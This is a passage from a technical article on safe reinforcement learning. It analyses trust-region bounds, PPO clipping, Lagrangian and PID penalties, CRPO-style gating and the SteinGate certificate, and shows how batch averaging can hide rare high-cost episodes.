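Bounds (a) and (b) already allow for such changes, since episodes the old policy rarely produces contribute little to any tail probability, but those episodes may account for all of the cost in the tail. Suppose 1% of episodes take place in a narrow corridor, where the robot drives carefully and incurs no cost. If an update makes it drive recklessly there and the cost of those episodes rises to 1,000, no tail probability changes by more than 0.01, but CVaR at 0.1 rises from 0 to 100. A batch of 20 episodes has an 82% chance of containing none in the corridor, in which case the measured divergence does not reflect what the new policy does there.

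Some recent methods for language models apply the limit at each token. *TROLL* (2025) moves the new policy's distribution for a token back to the edge of the trust region whenever it falls outside. Very few tokens need this correction, but those that do are highly relevant. Li and colleagues instead leave a whole response out of the update if the divergence at any of its tokens exceeds a threshold.

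In Li and colleagues' experiments on mathematical problems, training was stable with a threshold of either 0.05 on the largest divergence or 0.001 on the average. When they doubled the thresholds, neither rule kept training stable alone, but the two together did. This is evidence for checking both quantities, but it does not show that unseen states are safe. The paper's main guarantee requires the limit to hold in every state the policy could reach, and leaving a response out of the update doesn't reduce the divergence between the two policies. The rule on the largest divergence also discards longer responses more often, because they are more likely to contain a token above the threshold.

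Limiting the KL divergence in every state would make its direction harmless in (b), because the average would then be at most δ over either policy's states. Episode length would still matter, as in the trap example, where the divergence is equally small in every state. A limit on the total divergence of the episode would remove the effect of length. If the total is at most 0.005, no tail probability changes by more than 0.05, whether the episode has 15 steps or 1,000. However, this limit lets the policy change less at each step of a long episode.

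Work on long responses has also tightened the bounds on the error in a predicted change in reward. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) limits this error to four times the largest possible reward times the sum in (a). Li and colleagues give an example with 4,096 tokens, a divergence of at most 0.0001 per token and a largest possible reward of 1. The classical bound on the error is 1,677, and their best bound is 8.2, or 4.1 with additional information about total variation. Even 4.1 is more than four times the largest possible reward, although they describe their guarantee as non-vacuous. Their example also assumes a total divergence of 0.01 over the whole response. By (b), that assumption alone limits the change in any tail probability to 0.07, so the simple bound on the distribution is more informative here.

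### PPO's clipping

Many safe reinforcement-learning methods build on PPO, which has no explicit trust region. PPO computes the ratio r of each recorded action's probability under the new policy to its probability under the old one. If r leaves a fixed range, typically 0.8 to 1.2, in the direction that improves the objective, PPO clips r, and that action no longer contributes to the gradient.

Qi and colleagues explain how this relates to total variation. In any state,

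TV(s) = ½ × E_old[|r − 1|],

so clipping acts on an estimate of TV(s) from a single action. If the ratios of all actions really stayed between 0.8 and 1.2, TV(s) could not exceed 0.1. *You May Not Need Ratio Clipping in PPO* (2022) likewise finds that bounded ratios would enforce a trust region in total variation.

However, the ratios do not stay in the clipping range. *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization* (Wang, He et al., 2019) reports ratios above 4 on almost all its tasks, with an upper clipping limit of 1.2. Clipping removes an action's gradient but does not pull its ratio back, and gradients from other actions can push the ratio further out. The condition for this further push held for 25% to 45% of the samples examined, depending on the task.

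They also prove that the KL divergence can be infinite even when the recorded action's probability ratio is within the range. With three possible actions, for instance, the recorded action can keep its probability while one of the others drops to zero.

Clipping can also let through changes that matter for safety. In an example from Qi and colleagues, an action's probability falls from 0.99 to 0.80. The ratio is 0.81, which is inside the usual clipping range. If this action avoids a hazard and the robot meets 20 hazards in an episode, the chance of hitting at least one rises from 18% to 99%. Qi and colleagues replace the ratio test with an estimate of the divergence itself, and Trivedi and colleagues clip the square root of the ratio. Both changes improved training, but the tests still cover only states in the batch.

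PPO's updates can be about as large as CPO's trust region. Mustafaoglu and colleagues used the quadratic approximation to estimate the KL divergence of PPO's final update on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. It was about 0.004 with 2 passes over the batch, 0.011 with 10 and 0.039 with 40. Reward was highest with 10 passes, where only about a quarter of the divergence came from movement in the direction that most efficiently raises predicted reward. The rest of the movement added divergence but no first-order gain in predicted reward. Even at a divergence of 0.004, the last bound in the table is about 0.99 for a 1,000-step episode.

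### Predicting the change in tail risk

The bounds above limit the size of a change but don't give its direction. CPO's bound on mean cost gives more information about direction because it adds an error term to a predicted change. The identity behind that prediction requires a cost that is summed over steps, but whether an episode exceeds its budget depends on its total cost.

Chemingui and colleagues get around this in the proof of SteinGate's safety theorem. They add the running cost z to the state, so that

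z_0 = 0 and z_{t+1} = z_t + c(s_t, a_t),

where c is the ordinary cost of a step. In this enlarged process, the steps themselves cost nothing, and the only charge is h(z_H) at the end of the episode. The function h expresses the risk of interest. If h is 1 above the budget and 0 otherwise, the mean charge is P(C > d). Other choices penalise high totals more gradually.

Because z_H equals C, the mean total charge is E[h(C)], and the standard bound applies:

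E′[h(C)] ≤ E[h(C)] + Σ E[A_h(s_t, z_t, a_t)] + 2Hε_h × Σ E_old[TV(s_t)].

The middle term and ε_h correspond to those in CPO's bound, but the advantage A_h is computed from the final charge. A_h must depend on z even if the policy does not, because one more unit of cost stays within a budget of 25 when the running cost is 5 but exceeds it when the running cost is 25.

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024) use a similar technique in *Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* to control the highest cost of any single step. They add the running maximum to the state and count only its increases as cost. Step costs of 1, 3, 2 and 5 give increases of 1, 2, 0 and 2, which add up to the maximum of 5. They can then apply trust-region methods to the mean and variance of the maximum.

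The enlarged state makes a prediction possible, but the error term is still large. The last sum in the formula is bound (a) multiplied by 2Hε_h, so the error term is smaller than (a) only if ε_h is below 1/(2H), or 0.0005 for 1,000 steps. With h as the over-budget indicator, one action from the new policy must change the probability of exceeding the budget by less than 0.05 percentage points in every state and at every running cost. The advantages are also hard to estimate when few episodes in the batch exceed the budget. Chemingui and colleagues make the same objection to estimating E[h(C)] directly, and compare the cost distribution with a safe reference instead.

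## Switching on the batch average: CRPO and Lagrange multipliers

CPO predicts the next policy's mean cost before an update, but many other algorithms only react to the cost the current policy has just incurred. Lagrangian methods use the batch's mean cost to adjust a penalty gradually, while a gate uses it to choose whether an update should raise reward or lower cost. Either approach can hold mean cost near the budget, but neither reliably responds to rare, very high-cost episodes. How often they respond to such episodes depends heavily on the number of episodes in a batch.

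### The Lagrange multiplier and its lag

A Lagrangian method trains the policy to maximise E[R] − λE[C]. The *Lagrange multiplier* λ is the price, in reward, of one unit of cost. If Ĉ is the mean episode cost of the latest batch, the algorithm updates the price by

λ ← max(0, λ + K_I × (Ĉ − d)),

where the constant K_I sets the speed. The multiplier rises while mean cost exceeds the budget and falls while it is below.

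This rule reacts late. With K_I = 0.01 and a budget of d = 25, a mean cost of 45 raises λ by 0.2 per batch. If the mean then drops to 30, λ still rises, by 0.05. It peaks only when the mean reaches 25, so the penalty is strongest just as the policy comes within budget. Cost then falls well below 25, and λ declines until cost exceeds the budget again.

In *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) point out that engineers call this rule integral control, because λ adds up past errors. The multiplier lags behind cost by a quarter of a cycle, which is typical of a badly tuned integral controller.

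A model with one policy parameter x shows where the oscillation comes from. Let f(x) be the negative of mean reward and g(x) the mean cost minus the budget. Gradient descent changes x at the rate ẋ = −f′ − λg′, and the multiplier changes at the rate K_I g. Differentiating the first equation and substituting the second gives

ẍ + (f″ + λg″)ẋ + K_I g g′ = 0.

This is the equation of a spring with friction. The last term pulls the parameter towards g = 0, where cost equals the budget, and the bracket is the friction. If friction is low, the parameter overshoots and swings back.

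Stooke and colleagues add a term to λ that is proportional to the current error. In the model, this adds K_P(g′)² to the friction, which is never negative. Their full rule is a PID (proportional-integral-derivative) controller:

λ = max(0, K_P × (Ĉ − d) + K_I × I + K_D × D).

I is the running sum of Ĉ − d, which the algorithm resets to zero whenever it would become negative. D, the derivative term, is the increase in mean cost since the last batch, or zero if cost fell. It can therefore raise the penalty before cost reaches the budget, and it does not resist a fall in cost.

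They tested the controller on Safety Gym, the predecessor of Safety-Gymnasium. When a four-legged robot had to press buttons, the ordinary multiplier produced large swings in cost. The proportional term damped these swings at all four budgets tested, from 50 to 200. The derivative term removed the remaining overshoot. In a wider comparison, the proportional term reduced the total violation during training on all four tasks for every K_I below 0.1.

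Later results are mixed. OmniSafe's *Case Study* reports that PID control markedly reduces PPO-Lagrangian's most extreme violations. But *Saute RL* (2022) found no significant difference between PID control and an ordinary multiplier, even after considerable tuning. On its car-driving task, the PID version had a lower mean cost during training (13.7 against 16.7) but a higher 99th percentile (83 against 64), so controlling the mean better does not necessarily improve the tail.

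Tuning also becomes harder with several constraints, because the multipliers interact through the shared policy. *LOCU* (2026) found that PID control was relatively stable only for a narrow range of settings in a task with several constraints. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) presents a more general controller that also estimates and compensates for disturbances, but still uses the current cost level as its input.

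### CRPO: choosing one objective at a time

Constraint-Rectified Policy Optimization (CRPO) has no multiplier. Xu, Liang and Lan (2021), in *CRPO*, give the following algorithm for T updates:

1. Estimate the current policy's mean reward and mean cost.
2. If the estimated mean cost is at most d + η, where η is a tolerance, add the policy to a list and make one update that raises reward.
3. Otherwise, make one recovery update.
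4. After the last update, return one policy drawn at random from the list, with equal probabilities.

With several constraints, the policy has to pass all of them to receive a reward update. If it fails more than one, the algorithm may choose any failed constraint to work on. The updates can use TRPO, PPO or another standard method.

Once the policy is back within budget, CRPO switches immediately, whereas a multiplier can take many batches to fall to zero. Xu and colleagues tested both on two small control tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and swinging up a two-link arm, each with two constraints. CRPO kept costs almost exactly at their limits. The Lagrangian method also ended within the limits, but it over- or under-enforced them along the way and earned less reward. The researchers tuned its step size but did not include PID control, so the experiment doesn't show that switching is better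 than a well-damped multiplier.

For a problem with S states and A actions, their main theorem bounds two quantities with high probability: the gap in mean reward between the best safe policy and the returned one, and the returned policy's mean cost above d. Both are at most a constant times

√(SA) / ((1 − γ)^1.5 × √T).

Halving the error takes four times as many updates. Each update then needs a more accurate cost estimate, which takes about four times as many evaluation steps, so the total number of evaluation steps grows about sixteenfold. The bound is loose at realistic values. With 100 states, 4 actions and γ = 0.99, the bound after T updates is 20,000/√T times the constant, so even with a constant of 1 it takes 400 million updates to fall to 1. A second theorem, for two-layer neural networks, adds an error term inversely proportional to the eighth root of the network's width, so halving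 that term takes a network 256 times as wide.

Because the output policy is drawn at random from those that passed the gate, the reward bound applies to their average, and the last policy of the run may be worse. The cost bound is simpler to prove. Every policy that passed had an estimated mean cost of at most d + η, so its true mean cost exceeds d by at most η plus the estimation error. The theorem gives no such bound for policies that failed the gate, although the agent ran them during training.

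### A lower threshold for switching back

When mean cost is close to the limit, small random changes can flip a gate at almost every batch. *Constrained Proximal Policy Optimization* (Xuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) addresses this with two thresholds. Recovery starts when cost exceeds the limit and continues until cost falls below a lower threshold, which leaves room for several reward updates before the next violation. The idea comes from bang-bang control, in which a controller switches between two extreme settings, as a thermostat does.

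C-TRPO's rule of recovering to 80% of the budget works the same way. Milosevic and colleagues added it partly because training that starts from an unsafe policy can otherwise get stuck at the limit.

Xuan and colleagues also use a milder recovery update than CRPO's. It lowers cost as far as possible without reducing predicted reward. If no such update reaches the safe region, they use the one that reaches it with the smallest loss of reward. On a circle-running task, mean cost stayed within the limit with recovery updates but rose to 15, well above the limit, without them. This comparison removed recovery altogether, so it does not isolate the benefit of the lower threshold.

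### A rare, very costly episode

A policy whose episodes have a cost of 1,000 with probability 1% and zero otherwise has a mean cost of 10, so it satisfies a mean constraint of 25. The table compares two gates that trigger a recovery update when they close. The first is the simplest version of CRPO's gate, which closes if the plain mean of the batch exceeds 25, with zero tolerance. CRPO's theory instead estimates the mean with a critic. The second gate closes if the cost of any episode in the batch exceeds 25.

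| Episodes per batch | No costly episode in the batch | Costly episodes, but batch mean at most 25 | Mean gate closes | Any-violation gate closes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 85% | 0% | 15% | 15% |
| 39 | 68% | 0% | 32% | 32% |
| 40 | 67% | 27% | 6% | 33% |
| 100 | 37% | 55% | 8% | 63% |
| 1,000 | under 0.01% | over 99.9% | under 0.01% | over 99.9% |

With 16 episodes, a single costly one raises the batch mean to 62.5 and closes both gates. With 100 episodes, one costly episode raises the mean only to 10, and three are needed to close the mean gate. With 1,000 episodes, 26 are needed, while the expected number of costly episodes is 10.

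The mean gate stays open either because the batch contains no costly episode (*absence*) or because low-cost episodes keep the mean within the budget despite a costly one (*dilution*). Larger batches reduce absence and increase dilution. The jump between 39 and 40 episodes is due entirely to dilution, because at 40, one costly episode gives a mean of exactly 25, which passes.

This policy satisfies the mean constraint, so the gate should stay open, and it closes only because of sampling error. With an exact estimate of the mean, it would never close. Small batches therefore make a mean gate act like a per-episode check by accident, and this protection disappears as the estimate improves.

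A lower switch-back threshold hardly helps here. If the policy has barely changed after a batch of 16 with a mean of 62.5, the next batch has an 85% chance of a mean of zero, which would reopen the gate.

A Lagrange multiplier also dilutes a costly episode across batches. In a batch of 16 episodes, one costly episode raises λ by 37.5 × K_I, and each batch without one lowers it by 25 × K_I. If λ starts at zero, two such batches bring it back to zero and remove the penalty.

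Dilution can also affect how researchers report results. The plots in OmniSafe's *Case Study* show the distribution of episode costs, but OmniSafe excludes data points more than three standard deviations from the mean. In the example, the standard deviation is about 100, so a cost of 1,000 is about ten standard deviations above the mean. Such a filter would remove every costly episode from this policy's data.

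### What a batch without violations proves

Testing each episode separately removes dilution, but it can't detect an episode that is absent from the batch. If a policy exceeds the budget with probability p, a batch of N independent episodes contains no violation with probability (1 − p)^N. The 95% upper confidence limit is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/N), or roughly 3/N for large N.

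For 16 episodes the limit is 17%, so a policy that exceeds its budget in one episode out of six could still produce a batch of 16 with no violations. The limit falls to 3% for 100 episodes and 0.3% for 1,000.

Batches of this size are realistic. Chemingui and colleagues tested SteinGate, their distribution-based gate, on batches of 8, 16 and 32 episodes. It kept training costs within the limit at all three sizes, with more variation at 8. But no test can detect a costly episode that isn't in the batch. If a batch of 8 has no violations, the 95% upper confidence limit on the probability of a violation is still 31%.

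Showing with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of episodes exceed the budget requires 299 episodes with no violations. At 1,000 steps per episode, a run of 10 million steps fits only 33 batches of that size, compared with 500 batches of 20 episodes. Pooling earlier batches doesn't help, because they came from different policies and the trust-region bounds are too loose to justify applying their evidence to the current policy.

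The confidence level also applies to one batch at a time. If a policy's violation rate stayed at 17% for 500 updates, about 25 of the 500 batches of 16 would contain no violations.

### The case for averaging

A gate that closes on any violation can block almost all reward updates. Suppose a policy's episode cost is normally distributed with a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 5, and the limit is 25. About 16% of its episodes exceed the limit, mostly by a few units. With 16 episodes per batch, the any-violation gate closes 94% of the time, while the mean gate closes about once in 30,000 batches. If the designer cares about a total, such as wear on a robot, nearly all of the any-violation gate's closures are needless.

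The any-violation gate also becomes stricter as the batch grows. For half of all updates to raise reward, at most 4.2% of episodes can exceed the budget with a batch of 16, and at most 0.7% with a batch of 100. Collecting more data can therefore stop the agent from learning the task. In a task where every useful policy occasionally exceeds the budget, the gate may stay closed most of the time. The gate also ignores the size of a violation, so an episode with a cost of 26 has the same effect as one with a cost of 1,000.

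In Stooke and colleagues' button-task experiments, a multiplier with K_I = 0.1 kept cost under control but switched abruptly between almost no penalty and an overwhelming one, which lowered long-term reward. With K_I = 0.001 and a proportional term, the penalty stayed relatively steady, and the robot could learn from reward at every update. They also smoothed the proportional and derivative terms because the cost estimates were noisy.

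A batch mean is a reliable estimate of expected cost when episodes have similar costs, but a poor one when rare episodes have very high costs. For the bell-curve policy, the mean of 16 episodes has a standard error of 1.25. For the policy with rare costs of 1,000, the standard error is 25, as large as the budget, and reducing it to 2.5 takes about 1,600 episodes.

### Violations that cancel during training

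Theoretical work on learning under constraints has a similar problem, with the averaging spread over the whole of training. Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*, consider an agent that runs a new policy in each of K episodes. If c_k is the expected cost of policy k, there are two ways to add up its violations:

Signed (weak) violation = Σ (c_k − d)

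Positive-part (strong) violation = Σ max(0, c_k − d)

The strong violation is the same measure as the cost regret in the comparison of CPO and C-TRPO. Suppose the policies alternate between expected costs of 0 and 50, with d = 25. The signed sum returns to zero after every second episode, while the strong violation grows by 25 every two episodes. Because of this offsetting, which theorists call *error cancellation*, an agent can keep the signed sum small while being unsafe in half of its episodes forever.

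Lagrangian methods control the signed sum of violations almost by construction. After each batch, the update adds K_I × (Ĉ − d) to λ and resets λ to zero if it is negative, which can only make it larger. If λ starts at zero, it is therefore at least K_I times the signed sum of the measured violations. If λ stays bounded, the sum cannot grow without limit, but the cost can still oscillate around d because positive and negative violations cancel in the sum.

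Efroni and colleagues proved strong bounds for algorithms that plan by linear programming, but only signed bounds for Lagrangian ones. They left open whether Lagrangian methods could do better, which matters because linear programming becomes impractical for large problems. *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2023) attributes the difficulty to the same oscillation, which prevents individual policies from being even approximately safe.

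*Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (Müller, Alatur and colleagues, 2024) gave the first efficient Lagrangian algorithm with a strong bound. To damp the oscillation, the algorithm shrinks the multiplier slightly before each update and gives the policy a bonus for acting randomly. In a random problem with five states, the ordinary method kept violating the constraint, while the damped one settled down. Raising the learning rate made the ordinary method's swings faster but not smaller. Stooke and colleagues had found that a higher K_I made the swings both faster and smaller, but they changed only the multiplier's speed, whereas Müller and colleagues used one rate for both policy and multiplier.

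The table shows how fast violations can grow with the number of episodes K, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors.

| Algorithm | Type of violation | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| Efroni and colleagues, linear programming | Strong | √K |
| Efroni and colleagues, Lagrangian | Signed | √K |
| Müller and colleagues | Strong | K^0.93 |
| Two-valued multiplier (2024) | Strong | √K |
| Shrinking safety margin (2026) | Strong | Nearly constant |

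After a million episodes, √K is 1,000 and K^0.93 is about 380,000. The bound by Müller and colleagues implies that the share of clearly unsafe policies goes to zero, but halving the guaranteed limit on that share takes about 20,000 times as many episodes. Their experiments did better than the bound, with settings chosen by trial rather than from the theorem.

Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues (2024) introduced the two-valued multiplier in *Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization*. After each episode, their algorithm sets λ to zero if the estimated cost is within the limit and to a fixed large value if it is not. For 1,000 steps with a cost of at most 1 each and a budget of 25, that value is at least 40, so reward has almost no effect on the next update. This is close to CRPO's gate, but the cost estimate is deliberately optimistic to encourage exploration,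 so the penalty can stay off while the agent is still uncertain about a policy.

*Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (Zuo, Wang and He, 2026) instead tightens the limit by a margin that shrinks as the agent learns. Under a strong bound, the margin can't shrink faster than the errors it covers, whereas under a signed bound the margins only have to outweigh the errors in total. In exchange, the guarantee on reward is weaker, allowing the shortfall to grow as K^(5/6), compared with √K for Stradi and colleagues.

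All these results concern problems with a finite number of states, and none guarantees safety from the first episode. Müller and colleagues explain that, without further assumptions, an agent in an unknown environment cannot identify an unsafe action before trying it.

The strong bounds still average over episodes of the same policy. Each c_k is a policy's expected cost, so low-cost episodes can offset high-cost ones. The policy that costs 1,000 in 1% of its episodes has an expected cost of 10, which is below the limit of d = 25. Over 1,000 episodes, about ten would cost 1,000 each, and the total strong violation would still be zero.

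## SteinGate: a gate that tests the distribution of recent episode costs

Chemingui and colleagues presented SteinGate at the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence in August 2026. Like CRPO, it switches between reward updates and recovery updates, but it chooses between them by testing the whole distribution of episode costs in a batch, not just the mean. It compares the batch with a *reference distribution* that represents safe behaviour, and makes a recovery update if the batch looks too risky. The updates come from CPO.

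In the published experiments, this gate kept costs much lower than CPO did. But the published default settings reduce the test to a count of costly episodes, and the safety theorem doesn't cover the batch sizes or the update used in the experiments.

### The reference distribution

SteinGate divides each episode cost by the budget and clips the result at 1:

x = min(C/d, 1)

With a budget of 25, a cost of 10 becomes 0.4, and any cost of 25 or more becomes 1. Many of the resulting values are exactly 0 or 1, so the distribution has three parts: a share a₀ of episodes at 0, a share a₁ at 1, and the rest, called the *interior*, between them.

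The reference distribution has the same three parts. The designer chooses the shares at the two ends, a₀\* and a₁\*, and a curve for the interior. The default curve is the Beta(2,5) distribution, whose density is 30x(1 − x)⁴. Its mean is 2/7, or an episode cost of about 7. About 11% of the Beta(2,5) distribution lies above half the budget.

Clipping puts every cost on this fixed scale, but it discards the size of a violation. As with the any-violation gate, an episode that costs 26 counts the same as one that costs 1,000. Suppose one policy costs 26 in 5% of its episodes, another costs 1,000 in 5%, and both cost nothing in the rest. The first has a mean cost of 1.3 and a CVaR at 0.1 of 13, while the second has a mean cost of 50, twice the budget, and a CVaR of 500. Clipping makes their cost distributions identical, so SteinGate's gate opens equally often for both.

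The gate is closer to a chance constraint than to a CVaR constraint because it responds to how often episodes exceed the budget, not how far they exceed it. The size of a violation can still affect the recovery update, which lowers ordinary cost, but not when recovery starts or ends.

### The Stein discrepancy

SteinGate compares the interior costs with the Beta curve using a *Stein discrepancy*. Charles Stein developed the underlying method to measure approximation errors in the central limit theorem. Liu, Mackey and Oates (2026) describe in *Probabilistic Inference and Learning with Stein's Method* how a formula called a *Stein operator* turns ordinary functions into functions whose average under the reference distribution is zero. If the average of such a function over a sample is far from zero, the sample does not match the reference.

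For a density p, the operator turns a function f into

f′(x) + s(x) × f(x), where s(x) is the slope of log p(x).

For Beta(2,5), s(x) = 1/x − 4/(1 − x). Taking f(x) = x(1 − x) gives the function 2 − 7x. Its average is zero if the mean of x equals the reference mean, 2/7. In a batch where every episode costs 10, x is 0.4 and the average is −0.8. At a cost of 20 per episode, the average is −3.6.

A batch with the right mean passes this test even if its costs are spread quite differently. Other functions detect such differences. For example, f(x) = x²(1 − x) gives 3x − 8x², whose average also depends on the spread. The Stein discrepancy is the largest absolute average over a family of functions of limited size. SteinGate uses a version called the *kernelized Stein discrepancy*, which it can compute by applying a formula to every pair of episodes in the batch.

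The Stein discrepancy is useful for SteinGate mainly because it limits the difference in risk between the batch and the reference. Liu and colleagues recommend Stein discrepancies for distributions whose averages are hard to compute, because the formula needs only the slope of the log density. This matters little here, since the averages of a one-dimensional Beta distribution are easy to compute.

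The interior comparison penalises differences from the reference in either direction, so it also penalises a batch for being safer. If every episode costs 1, the average of 2 − 7x is 1.72, which is further from zero than the average of −0.8 when every episode costs 10.

### From discrepancy to certificate

Let h(x) be a risk score that rises from 0 to 1 as cost rises. The aim is to limit the policy's average risk, E[h]. If p is the reference and q is the policy's cost distribution, the Stein operator gives the limit in three steps:

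1. Find a function f for which the operator's output equals h(x) − E_p[h], the difference between the risk at x and the average risk under the reference.
2. Average both sides over q. The left side is then one of the averages that the Stein discrepancy limits.
3. Let B be the size of f. The average is at most B times the discrepancy, because the discrepancy is the largest average for functions of size 1.

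Hence

E_q[h] ≤ E_p[h] + B × SD(q, p).

The policy's risk is at most the risk of the reference plus a penalty for differing from it. Chemingui and colleagues apply this argument to the interior and handle the two ends separately. Their total discrepancy is

D = max(0, a₀\* − a₀) + max(0, a₁ − a₁\*) + w × SD,

where w is the share of interior episodes. The terms for the two ends are one-sided, so extra zero-cost episodes and fewer violations carry no penalty. The *certificate* is then

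U = reference risk + λ × D.

If U is at most a threshold ε, the algorithm updates the policy to increase reward. Otherwise, it makes a recovery update.

λ sets how strict the test is. Unlike a Lagrange multiplier, it is not used to combine the reward and cost gradients, so SteinGate avoids the oscillating penalties of Lagrangian methods. However, the gate's strictness also depends on ε and the reference.

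The proof that U is an upper limit on risk requires λ to be at least 1 and at least B. The default settings use separate weights, 1.0 for the two ends and 0.10 for the interior. The estimator in the paper's appendix also computes the square of the interior discrepancy, which is smaller than the discrepancy when the discrepancy is below 1. The algorithm therefore computes a different certificate from the one in the proof.

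### The argument for gating on a batch

A gate switches abruptly, so a single unusual episode could make training jump between two very different kinds of update. Chemingui and colleagues give three reasons why this should not be a problem for SteinGate.

They argue that the certificate depends on the whole batch, so "isolated high-cost trajectories are averaged through the empirical discrepancy" and do not change the mode immediately. They add that CPO's trust region limits how far the policy can move in one update, and therefore how abruptly the cost distribution can change. The two modes are also asymmetric. Reward updates continue only while the certificate is within its limit, and recovery updates lower cost once it exceeds that limit.

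Averaging is reasonable if most violations are small and random, as in the earlier example of a policy with normally distributed costs. But clipping makes an episode cost of 1,000 count the same as a cost of 26, so if other episodes can offset a cost of 26 in the gate's average, they can also offset a cost of 1,000.

The trust region's guaranteed limit, calculated earlier, is far too loose to help with 1,000-step episodes. The asymmetry helps only after the gate has detected a problem, and the gate can miss the problem because a batch of 16 often contains none of a policy's rare, very high-cost episodes.

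### What the default settings do

Whether the gate averages isolated violations at all depends on its settings. The paper's practical algorithm uses the smooth step

h(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−(x − 0.5)/0.02)),

if its two listed parameters are the centre and the width. This is close to 0 for costs below 10 and close to 1 for costs above 15. The average of h over a batch is therefore roughly the share of episodes that cost more than half the budget.

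Under Beta(2,5), the share of the distribution above x is (1 − x)⁶ + 6x(1 − x)⁵. At x = 0.5 this is 7/64, or 0.109. Smoothing the step raises the average to about 0.113, which is the reference risk. The default threshold ε is 0.10.

The certificate adds only nonnegative terms to the reference risk, so it is never below 0.113 and never passes, even for a batch that matches the reference exactly.

With the default values, the gate can still open, but only through an exception called the *empirical guard*. If the share of over-budget episodes is approximately zero and the batch's average risk is no higher than the reference risk, the algorithm uses that average in place of the certificate. Chemingui and colleagues describe the guard as a way to reduce variance when the batch is clearly safe.

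The gate therefore opens only if two conditions hold:

- no episode in the batch reaches the budget
- the average of h over the batch is at most 0.10, which in a batch of 16 allows about one episode above half the budget

The table applies this rule to batches of 16 episodes and compares it with a gate on the mean.

| Episode costs in the batch | Batch mean | Mean gate | SteinGate, default settings |
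|---|---|---|---|
| All 10 | 10 | Open | Open |
| All 20 | 20 | Open | Closed |
| Fifteen 0, one 20 | 1.25 | Open | Open |
| Fourteen 0, two 20 | 2.5 | Open | Closed |
| Fifteen 0, one 26 | 1.6 | Open | Closed |
| Fifteen 0, one 1,000 | 62.5 | Closed | Closed |

One violation in 16 episodes closes the default gate, so isolated costly episodes are not averaged out. The default gate is stricter than the any-violation gate because it also closes when too many episodes cost more than half the budget. A policy that costs exactly 20 in every episode meets even the almost-sure constraint, but the gate would never let it improve its reward. The policy that costs 1,000 in 1% of its episodes and nothing in the rest would pass 85% of the time.

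The Stein discrepancy does not affect any of these decisions. When the guard applies, the algorithm does not use the discrepancy. Otherwise, the reference risk alone is enough to close the gate.

These results are calculated from the published algorithm and default values, and the released code could differ in ways that change them. They assume that "approximately zero" excludes one episode in 16 (6.25%). With a looser tolerance, the guard would accept a batch with a single violation of any size. If the code divided costs by a limit larger than the budget, the cost levels in the table would rise in proportion, but the reference risk would still be 0.113.

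The theoretical version of the certificate averages risk over the whole reference, including the share at zero, whereas the practical algorithm uses only the Beta curve. This difference could reverse the result. If at least 12% of the reference were at zero and none at 1, the reference risk would fall below 0.10 and the certificate could pass.

Chemingui and colleagues suggest that if the gate stays closed, the reference may be too strict, and the designer could relax the shares at the ends or the interior curve. At the default values, relaxing the shares would not help. A higher a₁\* lowers the penalty for violations, but the certificate still starts at 0.113 and the guard still requires almost no violations. The designer would have to change the interior curve or the threshold.

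Raising the threshold would cause another problem, because the slope s(x) becomes very steep near the budget. For an episode that costs 24, x is 0.96 and s(x) is about −99. With the Gaussian kernel that the paper's appendix uses as an example, pairing this episode with itself adds a term of about 99² to the pairwise formula. In a batch of 16 interior episodes, that term adds about 38 to the squared discrepancy and, at a weight of 0.10, about 3.8 to the certificate. Taking the square root before applying the weight would reduce the 3.8 to about 0.6. An episode that costs 1,000 adds at most 1/16, or about 0.06, through the share at 1. The certificate can therefore penalise an episode just within the budget at least ten times as heavily as one that costs forty times the budget.

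### The safety theorem

The theorem concerns the policy after an update. It gives a condition under which the new policy's average risk is at most ε, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, where δ is a chosen error probability and not the size of the trust region. To cover the error term in the earlier bound on E[h(C)], the proof leaves a safety margin of λ_k × D_low. Here λ_k is the weight for update k, and D_low is a lower confidence limit for the total discrepancy. The margin is large enough if

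λ_k ≥ 2Hε_h × Σ E_old[TV(s_t)] / D_low.

The division by D_low is a problem because a policy gets its margin by differing from the reference, the distribution that represents safe behaviour. The closer the policy is to the reference, the larger λ_k has to be. If they match exactly, the discrepancy is zero and no finite λ_k is large enough.

Sampling error makes this worse. To obtain D_low, the proof subtracts an allowance from the measured discrepancy and sets negative results to zero. For m interior episodes, one part of the allowance is

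2√2 × M × √(log(6/δ)/m),

where M is the largest value that the pairwise formula can take. With 16 interior episodes and δ = 0.05, this is about 1.5M. The measured interior discrepancy is an average of values no larger than M, so it can never exceed the allowance. The terms for the two ends are too small to make up the difference, because M is in the thousands for Beta(2,5). D_low is therefore zero for every possible batch of 16.

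With 40 interior episodes, the allowance is 0.98M, and a further allowance for the shares at the ends adds at least 0.47M, so D_low is again always zero. The main experiments use only these two batch sizes, so the theorem's condition cannot hold in any of them unless the policy stops changing. If M is 9,800, its approximate value for an episode cost of 24, a measured discrepancy of 5 would give a positive D_low only with more than 100 million interior episodes.

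A larger λ_k would also leave little room for learning. The proof assumes that each update satisfies

current risk + predicted change in risk + margin ≤ ε.

With ε = 0.10, a policy with positive predicted risk can qualify only if the margin is below 0.10. For 1,000-step episodes and a trust region of 0.01, the error that the margin has to cover can be as large as 141,000ε_h, where ε_h is the largest expected effect on risk of one action from the new policy, across all states and running costs. To keep that error below 0.10, ε_h would have to be below 0.0000007.

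The published algorithm does not enforce this constraint. It computes the certificate, chooses a mode and takes a CPO step in that mode. It does not predict the change in E[h(C)], and it keeps its weights fixed instead of adjusting λ_k to each policy change. The theorem therefore applies to a different algorithm from the one tested, and the evidence for SteinGate's safety is experimental.

### The experiments

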